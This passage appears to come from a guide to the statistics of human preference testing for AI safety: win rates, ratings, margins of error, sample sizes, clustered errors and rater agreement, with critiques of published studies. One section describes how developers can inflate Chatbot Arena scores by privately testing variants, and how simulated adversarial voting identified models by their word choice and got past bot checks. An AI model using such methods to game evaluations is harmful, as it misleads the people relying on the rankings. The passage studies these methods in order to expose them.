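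Huang and colleagues looked for the most damaging deletions they could find, whereas losing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The result mainly shows that two versions of GPT-4 were practically level, so readers should treat them as tied. Basketball ratings were fragile too, since deleting 17 of 109,892 games was enough to change first place. The researchers suggest that MT-bench was sturdier because experts judged carefully designed questions. But it also had only six models, and rankings are generally harder to overturn when the gaps between models are larger, so the expert judges and question design may explain only part of the difference.

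Deleting upsets would be bad practice in safety testing, because when a careful model loses to a reckless one, the rater may have clicked the wrong button or the careful model may have given a dangerous response. The method is most useful for finding responses that a person should reread.

### Choosing which results to publish

Developers can raise a rating by testing several versions and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* combined records from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 2 million comparisons involving 243 models from 42 developers. It found that Chatbot Arena had let some developers test models privately and withhold the scores. Meta tested 27 variants privately before releasing Llama 4. The researchers, several of them from the AI company Cohere, disclosed that some of their own models compete on the site.

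To measure the effect, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Both scores had margins of error of about 20 points, so the difference was well within chance. A developer can exploit this by submitting many copies and publishing only the best score. With margins of this size, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. Part of this gap may be a real difference in quality, in which case publishing the better version is reasonable, but the part due to luck would disappear in a new test.

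The study also found that the most heavily sampled Google and OpenAI models appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, against 3.3% for the most heavily sampled model from the startup Reka. More comparisons make a rating more precise and give the developer more prompts to learn from. In a training experiment, a model trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with a Llama model on prompts taken from the site, according to an automated judge. With 70% of the training data drawn from Arena, the win rate was 49.9%. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%, so the extra wins don't seem to reflect a broad improvement.

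Ion Stoica, one of the site's founders, told TechCrunch in 2025 that the study contained inaccuracies and questionable analysis. The organisation argued that a developer who submits more models for testing doesn't make the process unfair to others. It had published a policy promising consistent sampling in December 2024, but the sampling figures above come from the following three months. Since July 2025, Arena has given extra weight to rare match-ups, which should reduce the effect of unequal sampling on the ratings but can't correct for scores that a developer never publishes.

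*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends publishing every score, including those from private tests, and suggests a limit of three private variants at a time. Developers can make the same mistake in their own safety tests if they compare ten checkpoints and report the winner's win rate from that comparison. Testing the chosen checkpoint again with new prompts and votes corrects this, but it requires a second round of rating.

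### Careless, arbitrary and adversarial votes

In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) studied how bad votes would affect the rankings of three mid-ranked models in about 55,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons. They first replaced 10% of the votes with random ones, as if some visitors had clicked without reading. One model rose from 39th to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed in 21st place.

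Random votes pull every win rate towards 50%. If 10% of votes are random, a true win rate of 65% becomes 63.5%. Shrinking every lead would leave the order roughly intact, so the moves of five places probably happened by chance among closely ranked models. The more serious problem in a safety test is that careless raters make a real improvement look smaller.

Votes for a particular model do more harm because they all push in one direction. Zhao and colleagues simulated a developer casting 10% of the votes for its own model. They did this for three models, and each rose by at least four places. A model that would otherwise win half its comparisons then wins 55%, which raises its rating by 35 Elo points.

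An attacker must first recognise the model behind an anonymous response. The researchers did this by counting how many words in a response were among those the target model was likely to produce. Their program recognised more than 91% of each target's responses and rejected 87% to 90% of the others. They also sent 100 automated queries to the live site in October 2024 and got past its checks for bots, voting "tie" each time to avoid distorting the results. At that time the site also limited votes from each internet address and checked for unusual voting patterns.

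Honest raters can be hard to tell apart from careless ones. Zhao's team asked four computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve education, on five qualities. Their agreement ranged from slightly below chance to modestly above it, even though they had clear guidelines and unlimited time. A site that removed everyone who disagreed with the majority would therefore also remove thoughtful people. Developers who recruit their own raters have little to fear from organised cheating, but they have the same difficulty identifying careless work.

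### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct way to deal with a changing prompt mix is to rate models separately by category, such as weapons, self-harm and harmless requests that sound alarming. But dividing 1,000 comparisons equally among ten categories makes each margin of error about three times as wide. Within a category, some models may also never be compared, even indirectly through other models. Moondra and colleagues found this among Italian creative-writing votes, where the fit still produced a complete order that no comparison supported. They propose publishing a small set of rankings, and report that five rankings cover over 96% of votes, against 21% for a single overall ranking. But a vote counts as covered if any of the five predicts it well, which makes high coverage easier to reach, since even a ranking and its exact reverse would together favour the winner of every vote.

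Style adjustment removes the effects of length and formatting from the ratings the same way Arena removes position bias, by adding a term to the fit for each feature. Suppose S beats R 60% of the time, a lead of 70 points, and the fit attributes 40 of those points to S's longer responses. The adjusted lead is then 30 points, or a 54% win rate.

The length adjustment can hide differences in dangerous detail, and it can also remove credit for useful content. S's answers are longer than R's refusals because they include a warning and a safer alternative. The adjusted rating estimates what would happen if both responses were equally long, which may be impossible without changing what they say. If one policy always writes more than its rivals, the data also provide little basis for estimating how much of its advantage comes from length. Researchers should therefore publish both the adjusted and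 unadjusted ratings, and examine the responses when the two differ greatly.

Rating several qualities separately shows where they conflict, but someone still has to choose a model. Treating each quality as a voter doesn't solve this, because the votes can form cycles. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) tested sets of three measurements, such as accuracy, running time and output length, and found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects. A developer can avoid cycles by giving each quality a weight, or by setting a minimum level of safety and choosing the most helpful policy that meets it. Both methods require a value judgment, which the developer can at least state openly.

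Social choice theory offers rules that don't assume a single scale. One such rule, the maximal lottery, assigns each policy a probability so that no rival would beat a policy drawn at random from the lottery more than half the time. In the three-way cycle, R, S and H each get a probability of one third. In the example where R came first despite losing to S, S gets a probability of 1 because it beats both others. The lottery doesn't rank the policies, and a small change in the prompts or raters can overturn the result. If R and H are the only candidates in the prompt-mix example, raising the share of harmful prompts from 42% to 44% shifts all the probability from H to R. Bradley-Terry ratings would correctly show the two as almost level in both cases. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* proposes a more cautious version that protects the worst-served group of users, but researchers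 must then decide which groups to count.

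## Sample size and margin of error

A measured win rate is only an estimate. If researchers repeated a test with new prompts, raters and responses, the same two policies would get a slightly different result. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For n independent judgments without ties and a true win rate p, it is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

When the win rate is near 50%, its standard error is about 0.5/√n, where n is the number of judgments. This is 5 percentage points for 100 judgments and about 1.6 for 1,000. The usual margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, and the win rate plus or minus this margin is a 95% interval. Intervals calculated this way contain the true win rate in about 95 of every 100 tests. Halving the margin takes four times as many judgments.

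The tie rule has little effect on the strength of the evidence. In the earlier record of 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses, dropping the ties gives a win rate of 62.5% with a standard error of 5.4 points. Counting ties as half-wins gives 60% with a standard error of 4.4 points. Both results are about 2.3 standard errors from an even split. However, dropping ties leaves a very wide interval when almost all the comparisons are ties. With 16 wins, 9 losses and 975 ties, the resulting 64% win rate has a 95% interval of roughly 45% to 83%.

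The standard error of a rating gap follows from the slope of the rating formula:

SE of the gap ≈ 173.7 / √( n p(1 − p) )

Near 50%, one percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 rating points. At 90%, it is worth about 19.

| Independent judgments | Margin of error, win rate near 50% | Margin of error, rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±68 |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | ±30 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±22 |
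| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | ±7 |

For a one-sided contest, it is better to convert both ends of the win-rate interval to rating points. A 90% win rate from 500 judgments, with an interval of 87.4% to 92.6%, becomes a lead of 382 points, with an interval of 336 to 440. The converted interval extends further above the estimate than below it.

### How many judgments a test needs

Researchers can use the same arithmetic to plan a test. They choose how often they are willing to report a difference when two policies are equal, usually 5% of the time. They also choose the test's power, the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size.

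With a 5% error rate, the observed win rate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. For 90% power, the true win rate must be another 1.28 standard errors beyond that threshold, so that chance pulls the observed figure back below it only one time in ten. The true preference margin, δ, therefore has to equal about 3.24 standard errors, or 3.24 × 0.5/√n. Solving for n gives

n ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63 / δ²

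| True win rate | Rating lead | Judgments for 90% power | Judgments for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 108 | 117 | 87 |
| 60% | 70 | 263 | 196 |
| 55% | 35 | 1,051 | 785 |
| 52% | 14 | about 6,570 | about 4,910 |

Only decisive judgments count toward the sample size, so a test with many ties needs more comparisons. If 97% of comparisons end in ties, as in the harmlessness tests in *SHARD*, collecting 263 decisive judgments takes almost 8,800 comparisons.

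Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgments needed, so human tests work well for large changes and badly for small ones. A few hundred judgments can confirm that safety tuning has changed a model substantially. But two neighbouring checkpoints might differ by only two points, and few teams would pay for the 6,570 judgments needed to find out which is better.

### How often real comparisons fall short

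Many differences between models in human preference data are large enough to detect with few judgments, but a substantial minority are not. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) examined 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena that had at least 200 decisive votes each. The median margin was 32 points, equivalent to an 82% win rate, which takes 26 judgments to detect. Six pairs had margins of 10 points or less. Their median margin was 7.2 points, which takes about 506 judgments to detect.

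Six pairs out of 34 is 18%, which doesn't support the suggestion in Lee's abstract that most comparisons have small margins and need far more judgments than researchers usually collect. The figure may be higher for some other kinds of data, since Lee found margins of 10 points or less in 41% of code comparisons, though in only 14% of image comparisons. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher. It discards ties, which Lee presents as a best case because a tie doesn't indicate which model is better.

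Lee also argues that a fixed set of carefully chosen questions makes differences easier to detect, citing results that varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Chatbot Arena as on MT-bench, a test with fixed questions. But almost every Arena prompt had only one vote per pair of models, so this calculation can't separate differences between prompts from differences between voters. The median margin in Lee's tables is also slightly smaller on MT-bench than on Arena, 28.5 points against 32.1. Fixed questions may still help, but these data don't show that they do.

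Lee recommends planning the full test with a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments. In one example, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot judgments, which implies a full test of about 731. But the pilot has a margin of error of 14 points, so the true win rate could easily be anywhere from 42% to 70%. At 70%, the full test would need only about 66 judgments, and near 50%, no practical number would be enough. A pilot is useful for finding confusing instructions, but researchers will get a more stable sample size by deciding beforehand what difference would matter and calculating n from that.

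Another way to save judgments is to concentrate on the prompts that separate the models best. Lee proves that this can't improve the worst case by more than a constant factor when all kinds of prompts are similarly informative. If most of the difference between the models appears on a few kinds of prompts, researchers can gain by testing every kind briefly and using the remaining judgments on the most promising ones. Replaying MT-bench data this way raised average power only from 6.7% to 8.1%, and Arena data showed no gain. The method may suit safety tests better, because two models often behave alike until a particular attack succeeds against only one of them. However, the result then applies to the selected prompts, not the original mix.

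### A gap of 22 points

A published harmlessness result shows how hard a small gap can be to interpret. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The researchers trained a "Public" model on the most widely supported rules and a "Standard" model on Anthropic's constitution, with otherwise identical training. Raters compared these two models and Claude Instant 1.2, with 500 comparisons for each pair.

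The Standard model scored 22.0 ± 8.9 on harmlessness and the Public model 0.0 ± 8.9. A 22-point lead predicts a win rate of 53.2%. With only the 500 direct comparisons between these models, the margin of error on the gap would be about ±30 points, so the interval would run from about −8 to 52. Only an observed lead of more than 30 points would count as significant, so a test of that size has only a 29% chance of detecting a true lead of 22 points, and any significant result would overestimate it.

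The joint fit is more precise because it also uses each model's comparisons with Claude Instant. With 500 comparisons for every pair, its estimate of the gap should have a standard error of about 12.7 points and a margin of error of ±25.

The paper's main text calls the harmlessness difference "only just statistically significant" without defining its error bars. If ±8.9 were a 95% margin, the ratings would be far more precise than 500 comparisons per pair allow, so it fits much better as one standard error for each model. Combining the two errors gives √(8.9² + 8.9²), or 12.6, which makes the gap about 1.75 standard errors. That is short of the usual 1.96 and gives a p-value of about 0.08. (The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the models were equal.) The paper may have used the phrase because the two error bars don't overlap, but bars of one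 standard error can fail to overlap even when the p-value is as high as 0.16.

Huang, Liao and colleagues also describe the result inconsistently. They label the score "Harmfulness" in the table and call it harmlessness in the text, then conclude that people found the Standard model slightly more *helpful*. Elsewhere, they describe the two models as equivalent in harmlessness. The data are consistent with a small advantage for the Standard model, but the sample is too small to confirm either a difference or equivalence.

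### Small studies

Tests of new training methods often use even fewer comparisons. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) had people compare 200 pairs of responses for each pair of methods, using a scale from 1 to 8. In one harmlessness comparison, their method averaged 4.51 and its rival 4.49, where 4.5 meant no preference. They printed the higher score in bold and gave no error bars in the table. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points, the standard error of each average would be about 0.14, or 14 times the 0.01-point difference between 4.51 and the midpoint.

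GPT-4 judged 1,000 examples for the same comparison and preferred Yang and colleagues' method 69.7% of the time. The margin of error is below 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain that preference. The larger sample doesn't make GPT-4 a better judge of harm, though, and the human raters saw almost no difference.

*MidPO* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) used half as many questions, the first 100 from a public test set. Eight participants judged the responses. The paper's new method had a safety win rate of 86.6%, compared with 82.3% for Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues' method. Both win rates are against Alpaca-7B, the starting model, and the participants did not compare the two methods directly.

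With one judgment per question, the two win rates have standard errors of 3.4 and 3.8 points. If the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of √(3.4² + 3.8²), or 5.1 points. The 4.3-point lead therefore has a margin of error of ±10 points and could easily have arisen by chance. Both methods answered the same questions, so the margin would be somewhat narrower if they tended to win and lose on the same ones.

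The two win rates correspond to a 57-point lead for MidPO over Safe RLHF on the Bradley-Terry scale, with a margin of error of about ±134 points. Comparing the methods directly 100 times would have reduced the margin to about ±69 with half as many judgments. Indirect comparisons are especially inefficient when both methods beat the baseline easily, because small errors in a high win rate become large errors in the rating.

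All six human win rates reported in the paper match the win rates from an automated judge, DeepSeek-V3, on a different dataset, truncated to one decimal place. This is probably a copying error, so the published numbers may not come from human judgments.

Qi and colleagues don't explain how the participants divided the work. If all eight judged every question, each method would have 800 judgments, and the same formula would give the 4.3-point lead a margin of error of ±3.5 points. The lead would then be statistically significant, but only if the eight participants' judgments of the same pair of responses were independent.

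### Correlated judgments

Judgments are correlated when knowing one helps predict another. For example, two people who read the same pair of responses often choose the same one. A rater who dislikes refusals tends to vote against the same model throughout a test. In a live conversation, a model that has already agreed to help with a burglary is more likely to lose the next comparison too.

Statisticians call such a group of related judgments a cluster. If every cluster contains m judgments and any two of them have a correlation of r, the variance of the win rate grows by a factor known as the design effect:

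D = 1 + (m − 1)r

The effective sample size is n/D, where n is the number of comparisons and D is the design effect, and the margin of error grows by a factor of √D. For example, if each conversation contains four comparisons with a correlation of 0.3, D is 1.9, so 1,000 comparisons are equivalent to about 526 independent ones. With the same correlation and eight judgments per question, D is 3.1. The hypothetical margin for *MidPO* would then grow from ±3.5 to about ±6 points, and the 4.3-point lead would no longer be significant.

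Even a small correlation among a rater's judgments matters when each rater makes many of them. The effective sample size cannot exceed the number of raters divided by r, the within-rater correlation, however many judgments each rater makes. Twenty raters with a correlation of 0.05 can therefore supply at most the equivalent of 400 independent judgments, too few to detect a 55% win rate reliably.

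An uneven workload increases the design effect further. Suppose 20 regular raters make 40 judgments each and 100 occasional raters make 2 each, for a total of 1,000. The appropriate value of m is the sum of the squared workloads divided by the total number of judgments, or 32.4, which gives a design effect of 2.6 at a correlation of 0.05. Using the average of about 8 judgments per rater would give only 1.4. The early crowdwork in Bai and colleagues' study was about as uneven as this example.

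Lee considers an extreme case in which all the judgments form a single cluster. The effective sample size then can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between judgments. Detecting a 55% win rate takes 1,051 independent judgments, but a correlation of just 0.001 limits the effective sample size to 1,000, so no number of judgments would be enough. A badly worded instruction that pushed every rater in the same direction could cause this kind of correlation.

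Lee reports negligible correlation in the Arena data, but only between judgments that share a prompt. Over 99.9% of the prompts appeared only once for a given pair of models, so there were almost no such judgments to compare. Lee's check also can't detect correlation between votes by the same person.

### The interval in the GPT-5 test

OpenAI's 95% interval of ±1.4 points for GPT-5's win over o3 on attack planning corresponds to about 4,450 independent judgments, which would be an average of 178 from each of the 25 red teamers. OpenAI did not publish the number of judgments, so the true number could be different.

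If the calculation treated these judgments as independent, a modest correlation within each rater's judgments would widen the interval considerably. A correlation of 0.05 gives a design effect of 1 + 177 × 0.05, or 9.85. This reduces the effective sample size to about 450 and raises the margin of error to about ±4.4 points, for an interval of roughly 61% to 69%.

The value of 0.05 is an assumption. It would mean the red teamers' personal win rates for GPT-5 typically differed from the average by about 11 percentage points. That seems plausible, since the three groups of raters in OpenAI's o3-mini test differed by about 10 points. OpenAI did not fully describe its method, so the published interval may already allow for some correlation.

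We can safely conclude that these red teamers' peers would also favour GPT-5, even if each red teamer's judgments are correlated. The correlation would have to be about 0.65 for the interval to reach 50%, and that would only happen if the red teamers differed so much that many of them strongly preferred o3. Correlation matters more when estimating the size of GPT-5's advantage. For example, a difference between 65.1% in this test and 62% in another would not be established.

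### Estimating the error from clustered data

Researchers don't have to guess the correlation if they know who made each judgment. A clustered standard error uses the differences between raters directly. If rater c made m_c judgments and chose policy A w_c times, and A's overall win rate is W, then

SE = (1/n) √( Σ (w_c − m_c W)² )

The sum is over the raters, and each term measures how far a rater's wins for A are from the number that the overall rate predicts. Suppose four raters make ten judgments each and choose A 9, 8, 5 and 4 times. A wins 26 of 40 comparisons, or 65%, so the expected number per rater is 6.5. The differences are 2.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −2.5, and their squares add up to 17. The standard error is therefore √17/40, or 10.3 points, compared with 7.5 points from the ordinary formula.

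The result is significant under one formula but not the other. The ordinary formula gives an interval of about 50.2% to 79.8%, which just excludes an even split, while the clustered formula gives 45% to 85%, which includes it. The true uncertainty is probably greater still, because four raters are too few for a reliable clustered error, which tends to be too small when there are few clusters.

The same problem affects automated tests that sample several responses to each question. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes clustered standard errors for this reason and credits Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, with measuring the problem.

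The bootstrap is a more flexible method. A computer draws raters at random from the original list, with replacement, until it has a new list of the same length, so some raters appear more than once and others not at all. The computer keeps all the judgments of each rater it draws, recalculates the win rate, and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of these win rates form the interval. For ratings, the computer refits the Bradley-Terry model each time instead of recalculating the win rate.

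Drawing individual judgments instead of raters would ignore the correlation and usually make the interval too narrow. If the same prompts also appear many times, researchers can draw raters and prompts separately. A judgment from a rater drawn twice on a prompt drawn three times then counts six times. This accounts for both sources of variation but tends to make the interval slightly too wide.

Which data to resample depends on the claim. A company that only wants to know how two models compare on a fixed list of prompts can keep that list unchanged, but if it wants to generalise to similar prompts, it has to resample the prompts too. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI similarly warns that its method for automated capability tests, resampling the model's repeated attempts at each problem, can understate the uncertainty for very small datasets because it leaves out some of the variation between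 problems.

### Testing many differences at once

A 5% false-positive rate applies to a single test. If a developer compares two equally safe policies in 14 harm categories, and the tests are independent, the chance of finding a statistically significant difference in at least one category is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. The developer could then mistake this noise for a safety improvement.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. Holm's method is less strict but still limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences reported as significant.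 It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is no more than k × 0.05 divided by the number of tests, and counts the k smallest p-values as significant.

Suppose five categories have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.045 and 0.300. Four differences are significant without correction, three with Benjamini-Hochberg, two with Holm and one with Bonferroni.

*evalci* applies Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg to every pairwise comparison, including any that a researcher might leave out of the report. Leaving them out makes the correction too weak, because it is then based on fewer tests than were run. Checking a test repeatedly as judgments arrive also makes false positives more likely. Researchers who check after every 100 judgments and stop as soon as p < 0.05 have about a 19% chance of a false positive by the time they reach 1,000.

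Strict correction for multiple comparisons makes real declines in safety harder to detect. A developer claiming an improvement should still correct strictly, but when the aim is to find categories where a new model has become worse, it makes more sense to accept some false alarms and retest each suspicious category with new prompts.

### When a test finds no difference

A small test will usually miss a real difference between two policies, so a non-significant result does not show that they are equally safe. If one policy's true win rate against the other is 55%, a test with 100 judgments will miss the difference about 83% of the time.

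In OpenAI's automated tests, GPT-5's non-reasoning version scored lower than GPT-4o on several kinds of harmful content. Three of the declines were not statistically significant, and OpenAI wrote that they could be due to natural noise. They could also be real declines too small for the test to detect. A confidence interval around each difference would show how large a decline is consistent with the data.

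To support a claim of equal safety, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose a range of win rates close enough to 50% that they would consider the difference unimportant, such as 45% to 55%. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the win rate and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside that range. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the method consists of two one-sided tests, one for each end of the range, each with a 5% error rate.

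The models in *Collective Constitutional AI* meet this standard for helpfulness but not for harmlessness, assuming the error bars are standard errors and the judgments are independent. A win rate of 45% to 55% corresponds to a rating gap of at most 35 points in either direction. The helpfulness ratings were 6.0 ± 9.1 and 8.0 ± 9.2, so the 90% interval for the gap runs from about −19 to 23, which is within that range. The interval for harmlessness runs from about 1 to 43, which extends beyond it. With a stricter range of 20 points either way, the models would fail on helpfulness too.

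Showing that two policies are equivalent within a given margin takes about as many judgments as detecting a difference of that size. If the policies are exactly equal, a test needs about 2.71/Δ² judgments for a 90% chance of showing that the win rate is within Δ of one half. A margin of 5 percentage points requires about 1,080 judgments, and a margin of 2 points requires about 6,760.

A developer releasing a new model usually needs to show only that it isn't appreciably less safe than the old one. A non-inferiority test does this by checking only the lower end of the confidence interval for the new model's win rate. If the models are equal, about 860 judgments give a 90% chance of showing that this win rate is above 45%. Even within that 5-point margin, the new model could be seriously less safe if its few extra losses involve very dangerous responses.

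### Rare failures

The standard-error formula doesn't work when a test finds no failures, because p = 0 gives a standard error of zero even though the true violation rate may be above zero. If the true rate is v, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent responses is (1 − v)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for v gives an upper limit of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. For a model with no unsafe responses in 300, the limit is about 1%.

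With 300 clean responses, the violation rate could still be as high as 1%. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean responses. Ruling out a rate above 0.056%, the rate of harassment that OpenAI estimated for GPT-5.5 in ordinary use, would take about 5,400.

Comparing two low failure rates is harder. Suppose one model fails in 2 of 1,000 responses and another fails in 8 of 1,000. The second has four times as many failures, but if the models were equally safe, ten failures would split at least this unevenly about 11% of the time.

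Correlation weakens the rule of three as well. If researchers sample ten responses from each of 30 prompts and find no failures, the 300 responses may be little more informative than 30. In the worst case, where each prompt either always or never causes a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/30, or 10%, instead of 1%. The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test, and an attacker will look for different ones.

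## Rater agreement and what disagreement does to a win rate

Two people who read the same pair of responses often disagree about which is safer. Sometimes they hold different views of harm, but often one of them has missed a detail or clicked too fast. Random mistakes make a real difference between two policies look smaller and increase the number of judgments a test needs. Researchers can estimate both effects from how often raters agree.

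### Measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It includes agreement by chance, since two raters who choose between two responses by flipping coins will agree half the time on average.

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. If a is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

Cohen's kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. To find e, the agreement expected by chance, researchers multiply the two raters' shares of each label and add the products.

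| | Rater 2: safe | Rater 2: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: safe | 960 | 15 |
| Rater 1: unsafe | 15 | 10 |

The raters agree on 97% of the responses. But each calls 97.5% of them safe, so two people labeling at random in those proportions would agree 0.975² + 0.025², or 95.1%, of the time. Kappa is therefore only about 0.38. If each had called half the responses unsafe and they still agreed on 97%, kappa would be 0.94.

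Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters by averaging over every pair of them. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the labels among the responses. Alpha allows for missing labels, and on a graded scale it can count ratings of 1 and 5 as a larger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5. In the example, alpha is also about 0.38.

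Gwet's coefficient, AC1, has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, the estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "safe" labels. In the example, estimated chance agreement is 4.9%, so AC1 is 0.97. A weighted version, AC2, handles graded scales. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) uses Gwet's coefficients because kappa can fall sharply when one label dominates, even if raters rarely disagree.

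The low kappa is still useful because it reflects the raters' disagreement about which responses were unsafe. Of the 40 responses that at least one rater called unsafe, both raters called only 10 unsafe. An AC1 of 0.97 would mislead a developer who was relying on these raters to find rare dangerous responses. Publishing all four counts lets readers see both the high overall agreement and the low agreement on unsafe responses.

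The choice of coefficient matters much less for side-by-side comparisons. If researchers place the responses at random and don't allow ties, raters choose the left-hand one about half the time. Chance agreement is then 50%, and all these coefficients come to about 2a − 1, where a is the observed agreement rate. Agreement of 63%, for example, corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.26.

### Agreement in published studies

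The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers comes from about 320 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 5 percentage points. Bai and colleagues called it poor compared with recent similar work, including *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. They also suspected that the sample was unusually difficult, because their preference model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. But even the workers Dai and colleagues had selected by testing agreed on safety at a similar rate, 66.53%.

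Raters also disagree about whether an attack on a model has succeeded. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli et al., 2022), three reviewers rated each of 1,000 attacks from 0 to 4 on how well the attacker had made the assistant "say something bad". Fleiss' kappa among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success (3 or 4) and failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attackers' ratings. Some of the first increase was expected, because Fleiss' kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as complete disagreement. If raters called about 35% of the attacks successful, as attackers did across the whole dataset, a kappa of 0.49 means that two raters would agree on about 77% of attacks.

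Raters also tend to agree less when the models they are comparing are closely matched. *Llama 2* reports AC2 values from 0.37 to 0.55 for its helpfulness comparisons, which used three raters per pair. AC2 was near the top of this range when one model clearly won, and lower for close contests such as the largest Llama 2 model against ChatGPT. Bai and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their preference model, which predicted people's choices less accurately when both responses were good. A developer who measures agreement on two very different models should therefore expect raters to agree less when they compare two neighbouring checkpoints.

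Raters with clinical training still disagree. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to users who showed signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence on the chatbot. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable, which OpenAI called fair. Kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, depends on the mix of responses. At 74% agreement, it would be 0.48 if half the responses were desirable, but only 0.19 if 80% were.

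Raters agree more when they are looking for something specific. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked three people whether each of 600 responses had refused a harmless request. The raters were not told which training method had produced each response. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.71. For grades of helpfulness, correctness and completeness, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.75 and 0.81.

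Some high agreement figures describe a panel's average score rather than a single rater's. *CASTLE* (2026), which tests whether models give safe answers to students with different needs, reports an intraclass correlation of 0.87 among ten experts. This coefficient is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the responses rather than the raters. *CASTLE* used the experts' average score as its reference. If 0.87 describes that average, the figure for one expert is only about 0.40, because averaging ten people's scores removes much of their individual error.

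### How random error shrinks a lead

Suppose every pair contains one response that is really better, and each rater independently picks it with probability q. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

a = q² + (1 − q)²

Rearranging gives 2a − 1 = (2q − 1)², and therefore

q = ( 1 + √(2a − 1) ) / 2

At 63% agreement, q is about 0.755. The typical rater picks the worse response about one time in four.

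If policy A has the better response in a share W of the pairs, it wins a vote when its response is better and the rater is right, or when its response is worse and the rater is wrong. Its observed win rate is

W′ = qW + (1 − q)(1 − W)

Subtracting one half from both sides gives W′ − ½ = (2q − 1)(W − ½), so random error multiplies the preference margin by 2q − 1. If q is 0.755, a true win rate of 65% appears as about 57.7%.

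The number of judgments needed is proportional to one over the square of the margin, so rater disagreement multiplies it by 1/(2q − 1)², which equals 1/(2a − 1). At 63% agreement, this factor is 3.85, so detecting a true 65% win rate with 90% power takes about 450 judgments instead of 117.

| Agreement | Chance that a rater picks the better response | A true 65% appears as | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
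| 55% | 66% | 55% | 10 times as many |
| 63% | 75.5% | 58% | 3.8 times |
| 70% | 82% | 59% | 2.5 times |
| 80% | 89% | 62% | 1.7 times |
| 90% | 95% | 63% | 1.25 times |

This factor applies only when the sample size is calculated from the true win rate. A win rate from a pilot test already includes the effect of raters' mistakes, so multiplying the sample size by the factor would count them twice.

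Random error distorts absolute labels too, because some acceptable responses get labeled undesirable. Suppose clinicians who agree 74% of the time each label a response correctly with probability 0.846, whether it is desirable or not. If a model's true rate of undesirable responses fell from 40% to 10%, a 75% reduction, they would measure a fall from 43% to 22%, a reduction of only 48%. The clinicians in OpenAI's review found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o, so if their disagreements were random mistakes, the real improvement was larger.

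### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that a right answer exists, that raters are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, and that every pair is equally difficult. None of these assumptions holds fully in real tests.

The 63% figure itself raises doubts about equal accuracy, because it compares crowdworkers with researchers instead of with each other. For two raters with accuracies q₁ and q₂, the formula becomes

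2a − 1 = (2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1)

The agreement rate between two groups doesn't show which group makes more mistakes. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers would be right only 63% of the time. A true win rate of 65% would then appear as 53.9%, and the number of judgments needed would grow almost 15-fold instead of fourfold. If the crowdworkers were the more accurate group, the effect would be smaller than the standard calculation suggests.

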